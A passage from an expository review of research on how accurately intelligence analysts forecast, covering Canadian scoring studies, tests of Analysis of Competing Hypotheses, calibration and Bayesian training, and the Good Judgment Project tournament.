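The analysts may have scored well because their questions were easy. Mandel and Barnes (2017) addressed this possibility in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, using a larger set of 3,622 forecasts. This time the researchers translated the analysts' words into numbers, but 1,609 forecasts (44%) were too vague to translate. The remaining 2,013 again showed very good calibration and discrimination, and the analysts were again underconfident.

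*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* describes two tests of the easy-question explanation. Key judgments, the conclusions that a report presents as most important, scored as well as the rest. If trivial forecasts were raising the average, key judgments should have scored worse. The researchers also separated the forecasts at or below 5% and at or above 95%, reasoning that analysts are nearly certain when a question is easy. These forecasts discriminated less well than the others and were no better calibrated. When the researchers gave all 1,609 untranslatable forecasts a probability of 50%, the whole set still did much better than several strategies based on guessing.

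These tests make it unlikely that a layer of trivial forecasts produced the result, but the wording of forecasts can also inflate discrimination. An analyst can write that a president will be elected or will not be elected, and the coders score whichever version is in the report. With 200 countries, ten of which will have a coup, the forecaster who knows only the base rate would write "5%" beside each country. This gives a Brier score of 0.0475 and, as before, no discrimination. If the forecaster rewrites half of the statements as "there will be no coup", with a probability of 95%, and five of the ten coups fall in each half, the Brier score stays the same. But half of all the statements now come true, so the base rate rises from 5% to 50%, and discrimination rises from zero to 81% of the maximum, higher than the Canadian analysts' 76%.

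So the 76% by itself cannot show that the analysts could tell a coming coup from a false alarm. The Brier score is a safer measure because rewording a forecast doesn't change it, but it has to be compared with a suitable baseline. Someone who always predicted the expected course of events, and gave it the right probability, would match the division's score of 0.074 if about one expectation in twelve turned out wrong. Outsiders can't easily work out how often expectations were wrong, because the public record of the study's data, *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2026), lists the probability, outcome, difficulty and importance of each forecast, but not its text.

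Putting the same questions to other forecasters, including one who always predicts no change, would settle the matter directly. Without that test, comparisons with the much weaker results of experts in academic forecasting studies prove little, and Mandel himself has warned against quick explanations of the difference.

The Canadian results also come from a narrow source. One division, whose director cared about accuracy, produced the 2014 forecasts. *A quantitative assessment of the quality of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel, Barnes and Richards, 2014) reached the same conclusions from 1,422 forecasts, some of them from reports by interdepartmental committees. This broadens the evidence a little, but it still comes from one government.

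### What readers would have scored

Officials never saw the division's numbers, so its scores measure the accuracy of what the analysts meant, not of what officials understood. *Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts From the Intelligence Consumer's Perspective* (Mandel, 2015) rescored the forecasts with the numbers that people in an experiment attached to the same words, and accuracy did not fall. But *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), which reviewed about ten years of the Canadian work and reanalysed its data, found that forecasts are substantially less accurate if readers rely on their own interpretations.

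The results probably differ because the 2015 analysis used the median reader, which cancels out most of the disagreement between individuals, but a minister is a single reader whose errors are not averaged out. Mandel and Irwin recommend putting numbers in the reports themselves. They also found that the analysts were accurate and underconfident whether or not they had assigned numbers, so in this organisation the numbers would mainly help the readers.

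### Scoring American reports without numbers

Researchers who want to score American reports usually have only forecasts in words, without numerical probabilities. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) therefore asked readers to supply the probabilities. The team, led from the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research contractor to the US government, applied this method to fourteen documents. Nine came from Stratfor, a company that sells political forecasts, and three from the defence publisher Jane's. The other two were the declassified key judgments of National Intelligence Estimates on terrorism (2006) and Iraq (2007).

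The researchers listed every unconditional forecast in its original wording, however vague. Three to six experienced readers wrote down the probability they thought the document implied, and the researchers averaged the answers. People who had seen neither the documents nor the probabilities judged whether each event had happened.

The Iraq estimate was difficult to score in places. One forecast was that outside actors were "not likely to be a major driver of violence" in Iraq. Two readers put the implied probability that outsiders would not be a major driver at 80% and 85%, and a third gave no answer. Of the two people judging the outcome, one decided that outsiders had been a major driver and the other could not tell, so the researchers counted the forecast as wrong. Another forecast concerned Turkey's determination to eliminate a Kurdish party's safe haven in northern Iraq. The readers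 gave 30%, 50% and 70%, the judges disagreed, and the researchers left it out. In all, 187 of 237 forecasts had a usable outcome.

The average gap between probability and outcome was 0.356, not much better than the 0.5 from always saying 50%. The forecasts discriminated weakly between events that happened, which had received 74% on average, and events that did not, which had received 52%. Calibration, however, was about as good as in Canada, with an error of 0.018.

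Lehner and colleagues blame how report authors choose what to write about. These authors leave out obvious forecasts and prefer to describe what will probably happen over what probably won't. As a result, 61% of the forecasts lay between 70% and 90%. A perfectly calibrated author who published only forecasts of 75% would have an average gap of 0.375 between forecast and outcome, however skilled they were. Readers can therefore learn something from a published report's calibration, but very little from its raw error or discrimination.

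Most readers worked years after the events, so they might have remembered the outcomes and adjusted their answers. The researchers tested this with three Stratfor documents that people read before the events, and calibration was about the same. An earlier paper, *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010), covers ten of the fourteen documents and reports slight overconfidence, with events happening less often than the language implied at six of seven probability levels. The researchers had expected much worse, because experts in many fields overrate their own accuracy.

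That paper also deals with forecasts that fail because officials act on them. A warning of war, for example, scores badly if it leads a government to prevent the war. Lehner and colleagues propose asking independent judges which forecasts influenced events and scoring those separately. They saw no sign of the effect in their own data, but they were unlikely to detect it with only ten documents, most of them commercial.

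### The classified reports

The documents in the MITRE study were mostly commercial, so the study is weak evidence about the quality of classified American analysis. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) applied a version of the method to 41 classified reports from 2012 to 2014, each a consensus of analysts from several agencies. Stastny and Lehner turned passages from the reports into 99 questions. Five experienced analysts inferred the reports' probabilities, with one to four of them answering each question, and the resulting forecasts scored poorly.

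| Probability that readers inferred | Forecasts | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 19 | 21% |
| 20–40% | 29 | 3% |
| 40–60% | 22 | 9% |
| 60–80% | 24 | 33% |
| 80–100% | 5 | 60% |

The calibration error was 0.097, about six times the Canadian figure. Readers took the reports to be predicting far more events than occurred, and fewer than one in five happened. Part of the error may have arisen because some questions were narrower than the passages they were based on. In the researchers' invented example, a passage about the risk of "widespread internal violence" might become a question about whether a clash would kill at least 100 people in a week, which is less likely. But this cannot explain all of the error, because the 28 questions that kept the vague wording had slightly larger errors than the precise ones.

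The inferred probabilities are a more serious weakness. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two readers answered, their estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more. A reanalysis in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (Mandel, 2019) found a correlation of 0.52 between what readers believed before opening a report and what they then said it implied. Their own prior forecasts were more accurate than the probabilities they inferred, with average Brier scores of 0.194 and 0.252 respectively. Mandel concludes that the study partly measured the five readers' own judgment.

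He is right that it can't fairly rank the reports' writers, but it does show what the reports conveyed to experienced professionals, which is what a policymaker needs to know. A score of 0.252 is no better than saying 50% every time, though the writers' own estimates may have been far more accurate.

### Whether agencies keep score

The Canadian work had few predecessors. Abbot Smith, who had been Kent's deputy on the estimates, wrote in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* (1969) that he had once tried to count right and wrong judgments and calculate the share that were right, but "it proved to be impossible." Later studies suggest he gave up too soon, although they also show how much a scorer has to leave out.

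*Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) reported that American intelligence agencies had never systematically evaluated the accuracy of their estimates, or at least had no publicly known system for doing so. Officials reviewed outcomes mainly when investigating conspicuous failures. Mandel and Irwin (2021) found that most intelligence organisations still did not track their accuracy and so did not know their analysts' biases. The Canadian tracking was itself a research programme, and it depended heavily on one director's decision to keep records.

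The lack of a scoring record can hurt analysts too, although they have their own objections to being scored. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, members of Congress held hearings and treated the agencies' surprise as another intelligence failure. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that if someone had kept a record, the agencies could have answered with evidence of how often they had anticipated other developments in the region.

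## Controlled tests of structured techniques and training

Agencies that did not score their analysts' judgments still trained analysts to avoid particular mistakes. Their main tool was the structured analytic technique, a written step-by-step procedure meant to make reasoning explicit and reduce bias. Psychologists have since tested the best-known of these techniques on working analysts, and have also tested courses that teach probability directly. The tests provide little reason to expect the technique to improve judgment, and somewhat more reason to try the courses.

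### Heuer's book and the official primers

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, wrote a series of articles applying cognitive psychology to intelligence analysis, which became the 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. He was particularly worried about confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for a view one already holds and give it too much weight. He thought most analysts picked the answer that seemed likeliest and stopped if the evidence supported it, so they may never notice that the same evidence often supports other answers just as well. His remedy was Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), in which the analyst uses a matrix to rate how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

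*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) recounts that structured techniques were largely optional until the intelligence failures over 11 September and Iraq, and became a staple of training after the 2004 reform. The US government's 2009 *Tradecraft Primer* says that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) "has proved to be a highly effective technique" when there is a lot of data to absorb, but cites no evidence. The British Ministry of Defence's 2013 handbook, *Quick Wins for Busy Analysts*, is about as enthusiastic. Two of the 2018 paper's researchers had worked with the people who teach these methods, and repeatedly met the attitude that analysts had nothing to lose by using them.

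### The eight steps

Heuer sets out the procedure in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*:

1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the significant evidence and arguments, including assumptions, and anything that ought to have appeared by now but has not.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis.
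4. Reword, add or merge hypotheses where necessary, and delete evidence that does not help to tell them apart.
5. Compare the hypotheses by trying to disprove them. The one with the fewest marks against it is probably the most likely.
6. Ask how the conclusion would change if a few crucial items were wrong or deceptive.
7. Report the likelihood of all the hypotheses, including the ones that lost.
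8. Name future events that would suggest the conclusion is mistaken.

Steps 3 and 4 depend on what Heuer calls diagnosticity, meaning how much an item of evidence helps to distinguish between the hypotheses. A doctor can infer from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but not which illness the patient has. Heuer illustrates diagnosticity with an invented matrix on whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein that he will not retaliate has no diagnostic value, because he might say that whether or not he planned to. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents do have diagnostic value, because they are more likely if he is planning an attack.

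Step 5, the most distinctive part of the method, gives evidence against a hypothesis much more weight than evidence for it. Heuer's reason was that anyone can compile a long list of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis. In later versions, analysts rate each item from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent) and add up only the negative ratings. Mandel and colleagues point out an odd consequence. Suppose four of five items strongly support hypothesis A and one strongly contradicts it, while hypothesis B has one mildly supporting item, one mildly opposing item and three neutral ones. A scores −2 and B scores −1, so under this rule the analyst should favour B.

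The rule resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's principle that science advances by refuting hypotheses. Mandel and colleagues think this misapplies Popper, who was writing about universal claims. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but almost no single report could refute the claim that Iran is developing a nuclear weapon. Heuer told readers, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision," and treated the count as a rough first ranking.

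### What counting inconsistencies leaves out

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. It multiplies the odds someone gave a hypothesis beforehand by how much likelier the evidence is if that hypothesis is true than if its rival is true:

odds of B after the evidence = odds of B before × (chance of the evidence if B is true ÷ chance of the evidence if A is true)

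Suppose troops are gathering at a border, either for a routine exercise or for an attack. Most such gatherings in the past were exercises, so the analyst starts with an 80% chance of an exercise and a 20% chance of an attack, which makes the odds of an attack one to four. Then three independent reports arrive, of field hospitals, extra fuel and cancelled leave. Each would turn up in 45% of exercises and 90% of real preparations for an attack, so each doubles the odds of an attack. Together they raise the odds from 1/4 to 1/4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2, or two to one, which is a probability of about 67%.

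An analyst using ACH would probably mark all three reports as consistent with both hypotheses, since armies also do these things in exercises. ACH counts only inconsistencies, so the hypotheses would tie at zero. Marking the reports "consistent" with an exercise and "highly consistent" with an attack would not break the tie. The analyst might even delete the reports at step 4 for having no diagnostic value. If the analyst breaks the tie by going back to the original view, the minister will be told that an exercise is still 80% likely.

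Heuer's chapter contains the beginnings of a better method. He suggests that analysts may sometimes want to write in each cell the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule uses these probabilities, but his procedure has no step for multiplying them together or combining them with the starting odds. The British handbook has analysts answer the same question, score each answer from 0 to 4 and add up the scores. In the border example, this version would correctly favour an attack. But it would favour an attack by the same margin even if only one gathering in a hundred had ever led to an attack, in which case Bayes' rule would give a chance of about 7%.

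The instructions also do not define "consistent", so analysts who read the evidence the same way could reach different conclusions. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five items count mildly against A and that three count somewhat more strongly against B. They differ only in how strong an inconsistency must be before they score it −2. All three give A a score of −5. The analyst who gives −2 most readily scores B at −6 and favours A, the strictest scores B at −3 and favours B, and the third scores B at −5 and has a tie.

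### Fifty British analysts

These flaws would matter little if ACH helped analysts in practice, but until 2018 there was hardly any evidence either way. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Lehner and Adelman's report of an early test at the MITRE Corporation, examined whether ACH reduced confirmation bias on a task closer to real analysis than the usual laboratory puzzles. ACH reduced the bias in people with no analytic experience but not in experienced analysts, partly because the analysts were less biased to begin with. Only 24 people took part, split across four conditions. Other early experiments used students or junior engineers and had no suitable comparison group. Yet a 2017 review described the evidence for ACH as highly credible.

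A later randomised experiment involved fifty analysts in training at a British intelligence organisation, with an average of about fourteen months' experience. Half took the organisation's half-day course in ACH and had to use the method on the test problem. The other half solved the problem in any way they liked and took the course afterwards. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, studied what the analysts wrote down as they worked, while Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami studied the analysts' final probability judgments.

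The problem concerned a man captured at random in an imaginary region, and the analysts had to judge which of four tribes he belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common twelve features were in each tribe. For example, 10% of the Acanda tribe were under forty, compared with 90% of the Conda. They also knew which features the man had, and the story included a truth serum so that nobody would doubt his answers. If the features are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives the correct probabilities.

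| Tribe | Share of population (base rate) | Correct probability after the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% |

The next table compares the two groups. Some figures in the last column cover fewer than 25 people because the researchers could not always reconstruct the reasoning of analysts who had no set procedure.

| | Using ACH | No set technique |
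|---|---|---|
| Listed all twelve features | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested whether the conclusion depended on a few assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Picked the right tribe as most likely | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
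| Average gap between stated and correct probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the four stated probabilities | 177% | 154% |

The analysts who used ACH were more thorough in several ways than those who did not, but they were no better at finding the answer. Both groups picked the right tribe about a third of the time, compared with a quarter for guessing. They also ranked the tribes about equally badly, which weakens the possible defense that ACH is meant to rank hypotheses and not to produce exact probabilities.

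The difference between 26 and 21 points could easily be due to chance, so this is weak evidence that ACH makes analysts less accurate. It is better evidence that ACH does not make them much more accurate, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 points in favour of ACH to 11 points against it.

ACH did teach analysts one useful skill, judging which features were informative. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with an objective measure, compared with 0.17 in the other group. But how well analysts did this had almost no relation to how accurate their final probabilities were. Mandel and colleagues suggest that ACH makes analysts look carefully at each item of evidence but gives them a poor rule for combining the items. They call this explanation speculative, and they had not predicted the result.

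Only five of the 25 analysts relied solely on evidence inconsistent with the hypotheses, as they had been trained to, while nineteen weighed the evidence for and against. The experiment therefore measured ACH as new analysts apply it after half a day's teaching, which is what an agency deciding whether to pay for the course needs to know. A strict application of the method might have produced different results.

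### What correction and averaging achieved

Mandel and colleagues used the same data to test a remedy that needs no training. The man could belong to only one tribe, so an analyst's four probabilities should add up to 100%. Most analysts' totals were far too high, perhaps because each tribe looked plausible on its own. The researchers replaced each set of answers with the nearest set that added up to 100%. For example, answers of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% add up to 120%, and taking 5 points off each gives 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%.

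This correction alone cut the average error from 23 points to 15, a 35% reduction. Averaging the corrected answers of all fifty analysts cut it to 9 points, 61% below the original. Groups of only three analysts produced most of the gain from averaging. Giving more weight to analysts whose original answers were more coherent did not improve the result.

These improvements are large, but the original estimates were very inaccurate. An analyst who wrote 25% for every tribe would have been off by 13.5 points on average, less than the typical analyst's error even after the correction. Copying the four population shares from the instructions would have given an average error of 9.5 points, roughly the same as correcting and averaging the estimates of fifty people.

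Mandel and colleagues also ran the procedure on random numbers and found that the error fell by a similar amount, which suggests that much of the gain comes from averaging away extreme answers. The analysts did have some real knowledge, because averaging more of their answers brought the ranking of the tribes steadily closer to the correct order, and this did not happen with the random numbers. An agency could use the method cheaply, provided that several analysts judge the same question separately and give numbers.

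### Tests with messier evidence

Other experiments used evidence that was less tidy than the tribes problem and closer to what analysts handle. In 2016 Martha Whitesmith tested the version of ACH that PHIA, the British authority on analytic standards, was then teaching across the intelligence community. The scenario, described in *The Efficacy of ACH in Mitigating Serial Position Effects and Confirmation Bias* (2020), was a disguised version of the intelligence on Iraq's biological and nuclear weapons that American officials had used to support the 2003 invasion. ACH did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or serial position effects, in which the order of the evidence sways the conclusion. The possibility that a source was lying influenced how participants judged information more than anything else did. The experiment was small and had less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized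 benefit, so it rules out only a large one.

Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, recruited 227 Canadian graduates online. Each judged six cases in which a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. The evidence was a background check, worded as "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants graded with NATO's code for rating sources. A grade of A1 means that the informant is completely reliable and the claim is completely credible, while F3 means that the informant's reliability cannot be judged and the claim is only "possibly true".

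Such evidence has no objectively correct probability, so the researchers measured coherence instead of accuracy. They first asked all the participants what probability they attached to each phrase and grade, then used Bayes' rule to calculate what those figures implied. For example, a participant might read "likely" as 75%, F3 as 55% and A1 as 95%. If the background check and an F3 informant point to a street artist and an A1 informant points to a gang member, this participant should put the probability that the suspect is a gang member at 84%.

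Participants who used ACH came no closer to the figures that their own assumptions implied than those who did not use it. Both groups' estimates were too close to 50%, by about 20 points on average, and their probabilities for the two possibilities added up to more than 100%. The cases also came in pairs that were identical except that the labels were swapped, so a consistent judge would give matching answers. Answers within a pair differed by 22 points for participants using ACH and by 18 for the others, a small difference on the border of statistical significance. The matrix also distorted the evidence. An informant whom participants themselves rated as no more accurate than chance still moved their ACH scores about a third as much as a perfectly reliable one. However, the participants were not analysts and learned ACH only from a single slide and the instructions at each step, so the experiment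 is weak evidence about how ACH works for experienced users.

Karvetski and Mandel also describe an earlier experiment in which participants judged three hypotheses before and after using ACH. After using it, their probabilities were less coherent and the averages of their judgments were less accurate. Participants also tended to treat two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as independent, which is a serious error if three reports all come from one source.

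Another pair of experiments tested the ideas behind ACH separately. In one, 161 staff and students at a British university compared two hypotheses against twelve items of evidence. The researchers chose the items so that people who counted only supporting evidence would choose hypothesis A, and those who also considered opposing evidence would choose B. Most people who saw the hypotheses in columns, as in Heuer's matrix, chose A, as did most who read the same information as text. Most people who saw the hypotheses in rows chose B. The matrix may therefore work better with hypotheses in rows, but the evidence for this is a single task with two hypotheses.

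In the other experiment, 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets solved similar problems. About two-thirds weighed the evidence on both sides without being told to, and only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone. Nine people used only the opposing evidence, as ACH prescribes. Just a third of them changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, compared with 98% of those who weighed both sides, but nine people are too few to prove much about the rule. The larger finding weakens the case for ACH more, because most participants didn't have the bias it is supposed to correct.

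### Whether accuracy is the right test

Defenders of structured techniques reply that accuracy is the wrong test, because the techniques exist to make analysts consider more possibilities and to let colleagues and managers see how those analysts reached a judgment. Heuer's chapter partly supports this view. He wrote that no procedure can guarantee a correct answer, that the matrix leaves an audit trail, and that analysts who disagree can use it to find the exact point in dispute.

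The breadth argument is the better of the two, because these experiments hardly tested it. They gave participants the hypotheses, whereas Heuer thought people were bad at thinking of all the possibilities. His example is India's 1998 nuclear tests, before which American agencies had reported no sign that India would test soon. Heuer argued that ACH would have led somebody to write down the hypothesis that India was about to test and was hiding its preparations, and then to ask whether the agencies could expect to see any evidence if that were true. ACH might well be useful for this even if its scoring is poor, and an agency could keep the list of hypotheses and drop the counting. The table from the British experiment also shows that ACH users were more likely to cover all the evidence and test their assumptions.

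The argument that ACH makes reasoning transparent holds up less well. Nine of the 25 ACH users reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix, and only one scored the evidence consistently across items. A manager who checked such a matrix would learn little about why the analyst had reached the conclusion. Some supporters also claimed more than transparency: Heuer wrote that ACH "increases the odds of getting the right answer", and the American primer calls it highly effective.

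Defenders also object that the test problems were artificial, because analysts almost never have exact frequencies and a complete list of hypotheses. Mandel and colleagues accept this but see no reason to expect a method that fails on an easy problem to succeed on a hard one. That is a fair reply about weighing evidence, but it doesn't address the parts of the job that the tribes problem left out, such as noticing a hypothesis that nobody has proposed.

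### When correcting a bias creates its opposite

Welton Chang and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, a leader of the Good Judgment Project, raised a different worry in *Rethinking the Training of Intelligence Analysts* (2016), that a technique meant to counter one bias can push an analyst past the right answer and into the opposite bias. Most biases come in pairs. People can be too sure or not sure enough, and they can rely too much on a base rate or ignore it. Agencies have usually assumed that they know which way their analysts err.

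Heuer reported that people who use ACH commonly become less confident and give more weight to the alternatives. He considered this an advantage, and for overconfident analysts it would be. But the Canadian forecasts scored by Mandel and Barnes were underconfident, and making those analysts doubt themselves further would make their reports less useful. Analysts forecasting military events in a 1975 American study, however, were slightly overconfident, and the NATO officials in Friedman's recent research were heavily so. The direction of the error seems to depend on the people and the task, so an agency needs its own records before it chooses a course or adjusts its analysts' figures.

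Chang, Tetlock and two colleagues later added that techniques can create random error as well as bias. If the steps are vague, analysts will follow them differently from one another and from one day to the next. Chang and colleagues called the agencies' failure to consider this "noise neglect". Karvetski and Mandel offer such random error as one explanation for why their ACH users gave less consistent answers to matching cases. They also suggest that following the steps may distract analysts from the problem itself, which would hurt the best analysts most, though nobody had tested this.

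### Calibration training

Calibration training is a more direct approach, in which people practise giving probabilities and see how often they are right. Weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players are all well calibrated, and all receive quick feedback on their judgments, which intelligence analysts rarely get.

Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested a commercial course from Hubbard Decision Research on 70 Canadian analysts. The online course takes three to four hours and consists of six video modules with practice tests and feedback. It teaches two main exercises. In the equivalent bet test, analysts choose between winning $1,000 if their answer is right and winning $1,000 on a wheel whose chance of paying out equals their stated confidence. An analyst who claims to be 90%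 sure but would rather spin the wheel is less than 90% sure, and should lower the figure until the two bets look equally good. In the premortem, analysts assume their answer is wrong, write down why it might be, and then revise the answer.

The analysts took similar tests on the populations of large cities before and after the course. In twenty true-or-false questions, such as whether New York had more people than Tokyo in 2020, they stated their confidence from 50% to 100%. In another twenty, they gave a range they were 90% sure contained a city's population, so a well-calibrated analyst's ranges would include the true figure about eighteen times.

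The analysts began overconfident on the ranges, which were far too narrow, and the course brought a large improvement. On the true-or-false questions they began underconfident, and after the course they were more so. Overconfidence on one task cancelled out underconfidence on the other, so average confidence after training was only one point away from average accuracy, even though the analysts were still miscalibrated on both tasks. Kelly and Mandel would have concluded that the course was excellent from the ranges alone, and harmful from the true-or-false questions alone.

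Analysts who improved most on one task did not improve most on the other. If the course had taught people to sense how much they knew, the gains should have gone together, so Kelly and Mandel conclude that it mainly taught them to be less confident. The course content supports this, since it tells trainees that they are probably overconfident, urges them to start with very wide ranges, and has them look for reasons why they are wrong. No comparison group took both tests without the course, so practice may account for some of the change, but it would not easily explain why one task got better and the other worse. The result, which comes from working analysts, is close to what Chang and Tetlock had feared. An agency that has scored its own forecasts and found overconfidence might still do well to buy the course, but it would have been a poor choice for the Canadian division that Barnes directed.

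### Bayesian instruction

In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (2015), Mandel taught analysts how to combine evidence with a base rate, the step that ACH leaves out. The brief training used natural sampling trees, diagrams that replace probabilities with counts of imaginary cases.

In the border example, a tree starts with 1,000 imagined troop gatherings, of which 800 are exercises and 200 come before an attack. All three warning signs appear in about 73 of the exercises (45% × 45% × 45% of 800) and about 146 of the gatherings before an attack (90% × 90% × 90% of 200). So 146 of the 219 gatherings with all three signs, or 67%, lead to an attack. The formula gives the same answer, but with the tree the analyst only has to count.

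Mandel gave analysts eight problems, each with two possible answers. For each problem, they stated the probability of both answers and then chose one. Karvetski and Mandel report that 53% of the analysts chose the answer they had rated more probable on all eight problems before training, and 83% did afterwards. The two probabilities also tended to add up to less than 100% before training, and training reduced this error. This is a large improvement for a short lesson, and unlike the calibration course, the lesson didn't depend on knowing which way the analysts erred. However, the problems supplied the base rates and the strength of the evidence, which analysts have to estimate in real work. Dhami and colleagues recommend Bayesian reasoning as an alternative to ACH and add that analysts may need software to apply it.

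Dhami and colleagues also point to a video game that let players make biased choices, explained the bias and gave them feedback. A single session reduced confirmation bias for at least two months. Most of these experiments had shorter follow-ups. Kelly and Mandel, for example, retested their analysts an average of about two days after the course.

These experiments tested people on puzzles, invented cases or general-knowledge questions, so it is unclear whether any of the training would improve forecasts of real events. The Good Judgment Project tested its own short training module on such forecasts in a tournament that scored thousands of people on the same questions.

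## Forecasting tournaments and the comparison with analysts

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, sponsored that tournament from 2011 to 2015. Earlier studies had mostly recorded how badly experts forecast. For a 2005 book, Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 political experts, who were overconfident and struggled to beat simple statistical models. But *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that Tetlock had promised the experts anonymity, so none of them had anything to win or lose. IARPA wanted to know how accurate forecasts could become when people tried to win.

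### The rules

Five university-based teams competed. Each recruited its own forecasters, devised its own way of combining their answers, and submitted daily probabilities on the same questions. The intelligence agencies chose the questions, on subjects such as oil prices, clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea, and whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that 199 questions closed in the first two seasons. They stayed open for between 2 and 418 days, with an average of 102.

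IARPA averaged the Brier score over every day a question was open, and a forecast stood until the forecaster changed it, so the rule rewarded people who saw an outcome coming early. Suppose a question runs for a hundred days and the event happens. Someone who says 20% for sixty days and 90% for the last forty scores 0.64 on each early day and 0.01 on each later one, an average of 0.39. Someone who moves from 20% to 90% after ten days averages 0.07.

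The benchmark was the simple average of forecasts from a control group whose members worked alone and had no training. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, recalled that IARPA thought beating this average by 20% would be ambitious in the first year, and set a target of 50% for the fourth. The Good Judgment Project passed the fourth-year target in the first year. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the project beat the control group by 60% in the first season and 78% in the second, and beat rival university teams by 30% to 70%. Tetlock attributed part of the gap between the project and its rivals to the other teams' mismanagement. At the start of the third season, the project took in forecasters from those teams.

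### Training, teams and selection

Good Judgment began with 2,246 people recruited through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. They were amateur forecasters, but all had at least a bachelor's degree and almost two-thirds had some postgraduate training. Each took about two hours of psychological and political tests. The project paid them $150 for the first season and $250 for the second, regardless of accuracy. It randomly assigned them to different working conditions to measure what each part of its method contributed.

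The first part was training, which took less than an hour. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that forecasters learned to start from the base rate in a set of similar past cases, average estimates from several sources, revise a forecast in proportion to the strength of new evidence, and watch for common biases. Trained forecasters had better Brier scores than untrained ones in each of the four seasons, by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7%. These gains are modest, but they lasted a season of eight to ten months and appeared in forecasts of real events, a test that had not been attempted for the courses given to analysts.

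In the last season, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used in a forecast. Those who cited comparison classes were more accurate, but citing the module's political advice, such as studying the main power players, had no detectable link with accuracy. This fits Jackisch's advice to begin with the base rate. It is weaker evidence than the results from random assignment, though, because people may have cited comparison classes mostly on questions where a good one was easy to find.

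In the first season the project also tried scenario training, which resembled courses the intelligence agencies already taught. Trainees learned to question assumptions, imagine alternative futures, and make their probabilities add up to 100%. Chang and colleagues found that it improved scores by 11%, about as much as probability training did. Mellers and colleagues, whose analysis included people who had answered fewer questions, found probability training slightly better. In both analyses, scenario training did better than Analysis of Competing Hypotheses has done in controlled tests.

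The training worked partly by reducing overconfidence, which most of the volunteers had. It might help less at an agency whose analysts are underconfident, as the Canadian analysts were.

The second part was teamwork. Teams of up to 25 people, and later up to 15, shared articles and argued about forecasts on a website. They were more accurate than people who worked alone, even those who could see how other people's forecasts were spread, which suggests that discussion helped beyond the benefit of seeing other people's numbers. Tetlock thought groupthink was a small danger because the teams never met and had no leader, but he described one question on which strong opinions made forecasts worse. It asked whether French or Swiss medical investigators would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some forecasters read this as an accusation that Israel had killed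 him and answered no because they rejected the accusation. The investigators did find polonium, which could have got there in other ways.

The third part was selection. After the first season, the project put its 60 best performers into five teams of twelve. Experts it had informally surveyed disagreed about how these superforecasters would do next, and some expected them to slip back towards the average once their luck ran out. The table shows the second-season results, with the published scores halved because the tournament used Brier's original formula, which doubles them.

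| Forecasters, second season | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| In teams, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the first week, untrained people working alone forecast only slightly better than someone who always says 50%. Superforecasters did better in the first week than the untrained people did in the last. Tetlock also reported that superforecasters looking 400 days ahead did about as well as ordinary forecasters looking 80 days ahead.

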